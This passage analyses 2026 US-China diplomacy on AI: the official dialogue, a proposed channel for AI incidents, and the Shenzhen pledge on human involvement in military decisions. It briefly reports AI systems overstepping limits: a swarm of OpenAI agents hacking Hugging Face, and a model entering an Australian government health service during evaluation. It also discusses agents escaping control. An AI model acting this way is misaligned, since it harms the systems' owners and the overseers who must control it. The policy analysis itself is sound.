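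### "Yet to be determined"

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. Bessent was leading the US side, and China had not yet named a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026).

Four days later, US officials briefed the press on Trump's trip. *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade* (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026) reports that Trump's aides were increasingly concerned about advanced models being developed in China and thought the two countries needed "a channel of communication" to avoid conflicts arising from the use of such models. The channel's form was "yet to be determined".

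News organizations quoted the official's next words differently. Hunnicutt and Bose quoted the official as wanting to "see if we should establish a channel of communication on AI matters", while the Los Angeles Times had "We should establish a channel". Only the first wording leaves open whether to establish one. Semafor's *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade* supports this more tentative version and adds that any discussion of AI would be preliminary, so the White House had probably not decided what it wanted.

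The officials were more definite about nuclear weapons, saying China had privately told Washington that it had "no interest" in discussing nuclear arms control at that point. AI was an easier subject, partly because the proposal was vague and gave Beijing nothing specific to refuse.

American and Chinese accounts broadly agree on who would manage the talks. An analysis from Fudan University, in Shanghai, cites Reuters reporting that the two countries' trade teams were now coordinating AI issues. It describes this as practical because those teams had met often and had a stable working relationship, which the officials who met in Geneva never had time to build. But it also predicts that the dialogue will lean toward trade, including export controls. In 2024 the United States had refused to negotiate about chips in a meeting on AI safety, and it had now given AI to the officials who negotiate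 over soybeans, rare earths and tariffs. This made it easier to arrange meetings, but also easier for the Chinese side to ask for something in return.

### What outsiders advised

In advice published on the eve of the summit, Singer recommended limiting the dialogue to extreme risks and beginning with how to test for them. Tests for AI models were still immature and differed between developers, and a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Singer suggested that the two sides compare how they run red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They should not reveal how they prompt models to give up sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. AI companies would advise the American delegation, because they know the most about their own products and about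 which disclosures would give away secrets.

Singer rejected trading chips for safety and thought a broad reconciliation over AI was neither realistic nor desirable. A narrow agenda fits this view because it leaves less to bargain over. It would not by itself create an emergency line, but it would bring together the kind of technical experts that the existing lines lack.

Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who had been in Geneva, was more wary and said the administration needed "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests". *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes the pattern behind such caution, in which Beijing says it is behind and obtains easier terms. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations under Obama. Washington came to believe that both had put American companies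 at a disadvantage. In 2026, China's own engineers admitted that it was behind again, and Remler said Mythos had impressed many of them "to the point of despair".

People in the industry disagreed about talks with China. Those who most feared superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, told the administration that talks were an existential necessity. Even at Anthropic, which favored diplomacy, some worried that Beijing would use them to restrain American companies just as they were about to succeed. The preference for targeted deals, each addressing one risk as the nuclear accord had, accommodated both worries, since a bad deal would do limited damage.

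The danger that Remler and the industry described depends on what the two sides exchange. A warning that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory reveals little technology, but comparing test methods reveals more, because good tests show what a developer knows about its model's abilities. Singer's limits on sharing are meant for such comparisons. The danger is therefore a stronger argument against an ambitious dialogue than against an emergency line.

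Members of Congress were also divided, but not along party lines. Semafor reported that Senator James Lankford, a Republican, favored talks and that Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft was likely.

### What the summit produced

Trump and Xi held their main talks in Beijing on the morning of 14 May. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention AI. It records that Xi wanted the two countries to "make better use" of their existing political, diplomatic and military channels. The ministry published the account that afternoon, and AI may have come up later in the visit.

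Bessent said in a television interview the same day that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state bad actors", in Lawder's phrase, from exploiting the most powerful models. He did not think the two sides would be having this discussion if China were in the lead, and he said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". This was a strange way to describe a joint protocol that the two sides were still negotiating. It also fitted Li's complaint that the United States was using safety to keep its lead.

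Trump was vaguer on the flight home, telling reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Asked which ones, he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." When a reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he said, "Could be." He first said that Nvidia's H200 chips had not come up, then said that they had. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* notes that nobody had signed anything and that H200 deliveries to ten approved Chinese buyers were still stalled.

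In the same conversation, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed cyberattacks and that he had told Xi, "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". Each president therefore knows that the other's government deliberately breaks into his country's networks. That will make it harder for either to believe a later call on a warning line that blames an intrusion on a runaway AI agent.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. The clearest official statement came from Beijing on 19 May, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a question from state television, said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's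 Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). The Star took this as confirmation of Bessent's earlier statement (*Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, 2026).

Guo confirmed that there would be talks but did not mention a protocol, terrorists or an emergency channel. The shared result was therefore about the same as at Woodside in 2023, an agreement to talk about AI with no published date or agenda. The motives had changed, because the dangers were mostly forecasts in 2023, whereas by May 2026 each government could name a model that worried it. Sullivan, who had found the Chinese less concerned than the Americans at Woodside, said that "their level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up".

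### From June to September

The two governments disclosed little about their contacts on AI that summer, but experts continued to offer them ideas. In *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute called for emergency communication channels for use after an AI-enabled attack on critical systems. Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University, warned in the same article that agreeing on where and how AI may be used would be "a tall order". Teng's proposal is poor evidence of Beijing's policy because he is an American advocate of engagement, but the newspaper's editors evidently did not object to the idea of a hotline.

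Chinese institutions were also studying the problem that had alarmed Bessent in April. On 16 June nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on the risks that Mythos posed to finance, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026). One of the hosts was Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose researchers have long taken part in unofficial talks with Americans. Chinese and American financial officials were now separately studying the same threat, which gave a Treasury-led dialogue at least one subject familiar to both sides.

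The official dialogue had apparently still not met by 10 September, when a column in Jewish World Review cited a Reuters report that it might meet that month, around Xi's visit to the White House. The column proposed a modest goal, that each side learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Trump had told reporters in May to expect Xi in late September, so officials on both sides needed something to announce by then.

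## The September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents

Bessent proposed the AI incident channel on Sunday 20 September 2026 to He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads on trade with the United States. The two men met in New York at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, one of the companies with early access to Mythos. Their talks were mainly about trade, including a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November. Both governments had announced the channel by Saturday 26 September.

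### From a proposal to an agreement

After the meeting, Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, which might meet again in about two months. The United States had also proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

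The two governments were quarreling over AI at the time. On 8 September, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a practice called distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

Recent incidents had also shown how a channel might be used. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Neither victim was Chinese. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion, but China would have had more reason to suspect this if a model had entered its systems.

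Neither government wanted to slow AI development. Trump called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese officials and state-backed media called similar warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "fearmongering" to help the United States. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A warning line was easier to accept than most safety measures because it would not require either country's companies to slow down.

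On the Monday after the New York talks, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line. He wanted to start discussing protocols for the main dangers, such as agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

China's account of the meeting does not mention an emergency line. Its only sentence on AI, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues". That Monday, Stanciuc wrote that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the American proposal. He Lifeng may have agreed in principle and left the announcement to Xi, since Chinese officials rarely commit themselves before the leadership does. Alternatively, Bessent may have announced an agreement a few days early.

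The trade teams kept meeting in New York and Washington until 23 September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing on People's Daily Online, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington that day for a three-day state visit, his first trip to the city in more than a decade.

At their meeting on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said that the presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue mechanisms and prevent misuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing seems to have cared more about the dialogue, while Bessent had spent the week promoting the channel.

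### The two texts

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) at 11:29 p.m. on Friday, 25 September. The first Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), followed about six hours later, on Saturday afternoon in Beijing. That evening, the Chinese government released a list of eight results. AI was seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. A separate paragraph after the list covered the planned memorandum on military crisis communications.

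Each government devoted three sentences to the dialogue and the channel. The table compares the American sentences, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese government's English text, published by Xinhua.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agree on the establishment of" |
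| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" |

The two governments' statements are worded so similarly that diplomats must have negotiated the text, as they had in Peru for the sentence on nuclear weapons. Both governments wrote that they had agreed on the purpose of the dialogue and had agreed to establish a channel, which means the channel did not exist yet.

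The channel's description is weaker than the proposal of 20 September. Bessent had spoken of a notification system, which suggests a duty to warn, but "communication channel" does not. Neither side has published a draft, but Beijing may have asked for the softer phrase, or the negotiators may have wanted a short one for a summit announcement.

Trump prefers "SI" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two presidents had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese government did not mention any such agreement and wrote "AI" throughout. Either Xi was more polite about the term in conversation than Chinese officials were in writing, or the White House overstated his reply.

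The difference in terms is harmless as long as American officials use SI for the whole field, but it could become a problem if a later administration returned to the older meaning of superhuman machines. A malfunctioning drone that China considered an AI incident would then arguably fall outside the American term. The negotiators can avoid this by defining an incident without using either term.

The American "by November" differs only slightly from the Chinese "in November", which would have ruled out a meeting in October. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange because they had already held one. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the New York talks had included the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks of 2024 did not count as the first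 because they took place outside that mechanism.

### Trade negotiators in charge

The commerce ministry's statement also shows that economic and trade officials are now running the dialogue. In Geneva, White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. In New York, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met with a vice premier, and China treated the subject as part of its trade talks.

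The change has clear advantages. He Lifeng is far more senior than the official Beijing sent to Geneva, so he should find it easier to get a decision from several ministries. The trade teams meet often, and the September talks were their eighth round. Bessent also has a practical interest in the subject, because he spent the spring helping American banks fix the kind of flaws that Mythos could find.

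Neither the US Treasury team nor the Chinese commerce ministry team would handle the early hours of an AI emergency. The Treasury does not investigate computer intrusions, and the commerce ministry does not watch for escaped AI agents. The two countries put security and law enforcement officials in charge of their earlier cybercrime hotline. The new channel will need some of these officials too, but neither government has said that they are taking part.

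Putting AI in the trade talks also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Greer on 6 November, just under seven weeks after the New York talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), records China's "serious concern over recent U.S. economic and trade restrictions" but does not mention AI. If Beijing canceled a round of trade talks to protest a new export rule, the AI dialogue could be canceled too.

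Bessent could not offer much on chips because the Commerce Department writes the export rules. He had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over them, though he later played this down, according to AsiaOne. Commerce's authority over the rules helps Washington keep export controls out of the AI talks, but it also means that He Lifeng will be complaining to someone who cannot change them.

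But Beijing wants the trade talks to continue. They have produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, whereas China would lose little if the military talks ended. The dialogue is therefore probably safer than the military lines in a dispute over Taiwan, but more at risk in a dispute over chips.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, at a dinner in New York for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said that Trump had directed the dialogue and that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance it. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner.

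Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the two sides to share their methods for checking advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to The Straits Times. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

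The exchange on testing is the most practical of these plans. If American and Chinese officials know how the other country's developers test a model for dangerous behavior, they can better judge a later message that a model has done something unexpected. The exchange would also give the two sides work to do when there is no emergency. The phrase about human judgment is much vaguer. It could refer to weapons, on which the two presidents reached an understanding in Shenzhen nine days later, or to any important decision that people might leave to a machine.

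These were American expectations. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed either topic. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to build the warning channel with China, which suggests that it was still unfinished. In the same report, Xie called for cooperation and careful handling of differences, and quoted the saying that the future is bright but the road is winding.

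Two days later, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), was blunter. It welcomed talks on AI risk but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. The Chinese delegation had made much the same complaint in Geneva.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about incidents. By 17 November, the day before the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders opened in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date.

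Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant this meeting. If so, both governments kept their promise, and the result was the understanding on military decisions. But a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for the meeting Bessent had described, in which officials could have worked on the channel's rules.

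Later reports leave it unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place. When Bessent listed the trip's achievements on CNBC on 20 November, he emphasized the military understanding, and AsiaOne's account of the interview mentions neither the channel nor a round of the dialogue. Four days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an essay for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or later in the month, but as of 6 December there was no clear public evidence that they had.

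Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. AsiaOne expects them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and does not mention AI. According to Wu, the presidents extended the truce by two months in September, which moves its expiry to about 10 January. The truce will therefore be urgent in Miami, and Bessent and He Lifeng may have little time for the channel. But they will both be there, and could announce a contact point or a date for the next round without much preparation.

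### What neither government has published

By early December, the public record still left out most of what a duty officer would need to know:

- what kind of incident should trigger a warning
- which office sends and receives warnings in each capital, and whether it is open at night
- how soon a government should send a warning, and how soon the other should reply
- whether either government has a duty to warn or to answer
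- how an AI company's report of an incident would reach the channel

Some of this may exist in private. Governments often keep the working details of crisis lines confidential, and some, such as telephone numbers, should not be published. But at least the companies that would have to report incidents need to know the trigger, and there is no sign that they have been told.

American officials have described the trigger for using the channel in different ways. On 20 September, Bessent said it was for incidents that could threaten national security, and in November he said it was for serious incidents involving a country's own models. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified under the first description, because the victim was a company, but it probably would have under the second, because the agents belonged to an American developer and did real damage.

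The Australian case is harder. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records, so the harm appears to have been small. If the same model had entered a server at China's health ministry, American officials might have judged the incident too minor to report, while Chinese investigators would have found American software inside a government network. A threshold based only on damage would miss this case, although the risk of misattribution would be high.

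Bessent's reference to a country's own models raises another problem. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, and on 20 November Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country runs such a model on rented computers to carry out an attack, Beijing may not know until the victim complains. The victim's government would then have to make the first call, to ask about the attack rather than warn of it.

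The role of companies is also unsettled. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of a role for the private sector was a key gap in the proposal. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, rather than a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. His view is reasonable as a guide to who should pay for the damage, but a company that expects blame has a reason to investigate quietly before it tells the government, which would delay a warning to Beijing.

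### An empty announcement or a useful address

One reason to call the agreement empty is that it contains so little. Wu reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement was "light on details". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarized by EconoTimes, that one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two countries share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

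Harjani thought both countries could easily set up a notification system but questioned whether they would use it well. He also expected it to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage. The second point is true, but a warning line can be useful without reducing competition. The Washington-Moscow hotline was useful in June 1967, even though it did not end the nuclear arms race.

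Abiri calls the channel a good first step but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. Even then, a government can use it to warn the other before any harm reaches that country, if it calls as soon as a developer loses control of a model. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such rules could prevent some incidents, but they would be much harder to agree on, since Trump does not want new guardrails and Beijing objects to measures that might stop it from catching up.

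Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes the best case for the agreement. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries only have to acknowledge that they share certain vulnerabilities, and do not need to trust each other first. Named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way of classifying incidents would then help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consulting firm, was also positive about the New York talks because both sides had committed to continue, but he thought "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

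Sun is probably right about setting up a line. Washington and Moscow trusted each other very little in 1963, yet they set one up within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Trust matters more once a message arrives. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. These exchanges would let each side test the other's accuracy before an emergency.

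In September the two presidents agreed to create a point of contact for AI incidents, but by Bessent's account the work was still under way in November. The argument that an agreed contact is useful in itself assumes that one exists. Until the presidents name an office, the closest substitute is the working relationship between Bessent and He Lifeng. That is an improvement on 2024, when a Chinese official who found an American AI agent in a bank's network would have had no obvious counterpart in Washington. He Lifeng's staff could now raise the matter with the Treasury and cite an agreement between the presidents. This might work for an incident that unfolds over several days, but an agent that spreads through a network overnight would probably do its damage before either man's staff had found the right expert to call.

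## The Shenzhen pledge of November 2026 on military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump opened with trade, farm exports, oil shipments and Iran's nuclear program. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on a rule for AI in military decisions, and counted it among the trip's major achievements.

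### Three wordings in one interview

Bessent described the rule in three ways, according to AsiaOne. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" unless a person takes part.

These phrases differ in scope. "Any military decisions" covers everything down to the route of a supply truck, while "major military actions" excludes minor ones. The sentence about launching an operation is narrower still, covering only the start. AsiaOne's summary also mentions "other safeguards" but doesn't name any.

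People often speak imprecisely in interviews, and Bessent runs the Treasury, which does not command military forces. The differences matter because the two governments have not published an agreed sentence. The title of the White House's fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), emphasizes economic gains, and the press has relied on Bessent for the details of the pledge.

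### What Beijing confirmed

The Chinese readout has one sentence on the dangers of AI. In the English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The fuller Chinese text, which China Military carried, does not mention military decisions, weapons or guardrails. It presents the sentence on human control as Xi's view of what the two countries should do. A separate paragraph covers what the two sides agreed about an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". In the same text, Trump proposes closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

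Beijing has therefore confirmed a general principle it already held, but not the specific pledge. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version and seen no reason to publicize it. Or he may have repeated the usual Chinese line about human control, and the Americans may have heard a commitment on military operations. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because in Lima the Chinese foreign ministry did publish a sentence on military AI that matched the American one. The Shenzhen readout also lists four Chinese officials at the meeting, none of them from the armed forces.

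Trump gave a third account, telling NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and adding that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The report converts its dollar figures into yen and may be a translation, so Trump's exact words are uncertain. Even as quoted, he said only that guardrails are good to have, whereas the headline says the leaders agreed on them. The report doesn't connect the guardrails with military decisions, so they could be Bessent's pledge under another name or a separate idea.

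The presidents did issue a written declaration that day, jointly with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. It said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted easily beside the one on nuclear war and committed Russia to the principle agreed in Peru.

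### Compared with the Peru accord

| | Peru, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation" |
| What the human must do | Control the decision | Be "involved" |
| Record | Matching sentences in both governments' written accounts | Bessent's interview the next day |
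| Who has confirmed it | Both governments | Bessent; China has confirmed only that AI should stay under human control |

The Shenzhen pledge covers more decisions than the Peru commitment, but it requires human involvement rather than control. An officer who watches a screen while a program directs an attack is involved in it, but controls it only if he or she can refuse or stop it. Bessent's phrase "decisions that SI makes" implies that the machine decides and the person takes some part, whereas the Peru sentence leaves the decision with the person. A nuclear strike is a major military action, so both commitments apply to it, and the Peru commitment is stricter.

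### A drone swarm under each wording

Suppose a commander approves an attack by forty drones on the air defenses around an enemy harbor. The drones are allowed to search an area ten kilometers across for two hours and strike only radars and missile launchers. Once they are in the air, their software decides which vehicles are launchers and which drone hits each one, without anyone approving the individual strikes.

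The swarm complies with the wording about major operations because a human launched the operation. It violates the wording about "any military decisions" because destroying a particular truck is a military decision, and no human took part in it. The commander could argue that setting the area, the time limit and the permitted targets was enough involvement. But then "any" would add almost nothing, since an officer approves the start of nearly every operation. Under "major military actions", compliance depends on whether the action is the whole attack or each strike.

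Neither navy could accept the widest wording if taken literally. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, noted that American and Chinese nuclear command still required a human decision but that shipboard defense systems did not. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to fire, so requiring a person to take part in every such decision would mean switching it off. The two presidents seem unlikely to have agreed to that in an hour of talks that also covered soybeans. Bessent's narrower phrases are probably closer to what they meant.

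The narrower phrases limit the rule to "major" actions and so leave out small automatic ones, which are among the most likely reasons to need an emergency line. If a ship's defense system mistook a patrol aircraft for a missile and shot it down, no staff officer would call those few seconds of fire a major operation. The two governments needed 11 days to settle the collision of 2001, even though it involved only two aircraft.

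### What the two countries already allow

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on such weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", which depend on the weapon and the situation, but a person need not approve each shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise, including those that protect ships and bases from missile salvos, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

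The reasoning behind this approach is that a person can be responsible for a weapon without approving everything it does. NSCAI, the congressional commission that proposed a pledge on nuclear weapons in 2021, said that people "can and should be held accountable" for every autonomous weapon, from its design and testing to what it does in combat. The harbor swarm could pass an American review if tests showed that it reliably distinguished launchers from fire engines.

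China set out its position in a 2022 paper for UN weapons talks in Geneva, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable kind has five basic characteristics:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
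- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon apparently has to have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time. The harbor swarm would be acceptable to China as long as the commander could call it back. Even if the drones lost radio contact and nobody could stop them, they would not meet the whole definition, because they would still be choosing among targets. China's list rules out very few weapons that armed forces would want to buy. Kania (2020) reported that China's armed forces and arms industry were already investing in robotics and swarming.

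Both policies therefore permit the harbor swarm. Like the Peru sentence, the narrow version of the Shenzhen pledge requires neither country to change anything, while the broad version would require both to rewrite their rules.

Recent statements and disputes give little sign that either government intends the broad version. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, criticizes the Trump administration for pressing Anthropic to drop the limits that kept its Claude models out of fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the government told agencies to phase out its products, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon may have wanted the restriction removed without planning to field such weapons, and its own directive would still apply to them. But a department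 willing to accept human involvement in "any" decision would have had little reason to fight over that restriction a few months before the pledge.

China's defense ministry used the dispute to present China as the more careful power. Its spokesman Jiang Bin said in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Yet Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI. At the summit where they declined, Li Chijiang of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department urged states to abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage". According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the American declaration of 2023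 remains in force but seems to get little attention.

### More exact rules from two experts

The joint Brookings proposal of September 2026 suggests what a more precise pledge might contain. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote it after taking part in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their recommendations.

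Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, which would raise the risk of misattribution. This rule would cover an intrusion that seemed minor to whoever launched it until it reached a nuclear network, which a rule about "major" operations might not.

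Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare and a military hotline for AI incidents. The ban on nuclear decisions restates the Peru principle, and the ban on attacks extends it from a country's own weapons to its rival's command network, where a mistake could be just as dangerous.

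Both proposals would allow cyberattacks ordered by a person. This makes them easier to accept, since each government knows that the other breaks into its networks. Automatic defense is harder to fit into these rules. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A rule about who may start an attack does not clearly apply to a program that strikes back, so the two governments would have to say whether it does.

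Jiang's proposal for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" applies most directly to the Shenzhen pledge. Without a shared definition, Jiang argues, both countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Experts have worked on the vocabulary for years and still have two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, which Brookings calls "parallel". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) observes that Chinese experts have begun to spell out what meaningful human control requires, while the American terminology does not include it.

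The disagreement is partly about when humans have to exercise control. Annett and Giordano argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that human approval of each strike comes far too late to count as control. In the harbor attack, a tired operator who clicked "approve" forty times would satisfy Bessent's widest wording. But the commander's choice of area, time and targets would probably do more to protect a hospital next to the port. A useful definition would have to cover those earlier choices as well as the power to stop the attack.

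Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals, and it is unclear who would negotiate them. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. Washington has no equivalent office and divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. Trade negotiators handle the official dialogue. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute, quoted in the South China Morning Post in July, said a global treaty was not a realistic alternative for now. He hoped Washington and Beijing would instead consider a moratorium on crossing dangerous technical thresholds, which scientists would define.

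### Whether Peru led to Shenzhen

The order of events supports the view that the Peru agreement was a stepping stone. In 2024 Biden and Xi accepted human control of one military decision, and in 2026, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi applied a similar idea to many. Experts had recommended such progress in between. Chinese scholars also read the Peru agreement more broadly than its text, with Tsinghua CISS describing it as "a clear red line" on the militarization of AI. That reading would have made a broader pledge easier to defend in Beijing.

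An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) had urged Trump and Xi to build on the Peru agreement by having their governments work out implementation and verification, and by bringing in other nuclear powers. The published accounts of Shenzhen describe neither step, and neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the Chinese readout refers to Peru. Biden's officials spent more than a year negotiating the one sentence agreed in Peru, which both governments then published. The Shenzhen pledge is broader but more loosely worded, and only the American side has described it.

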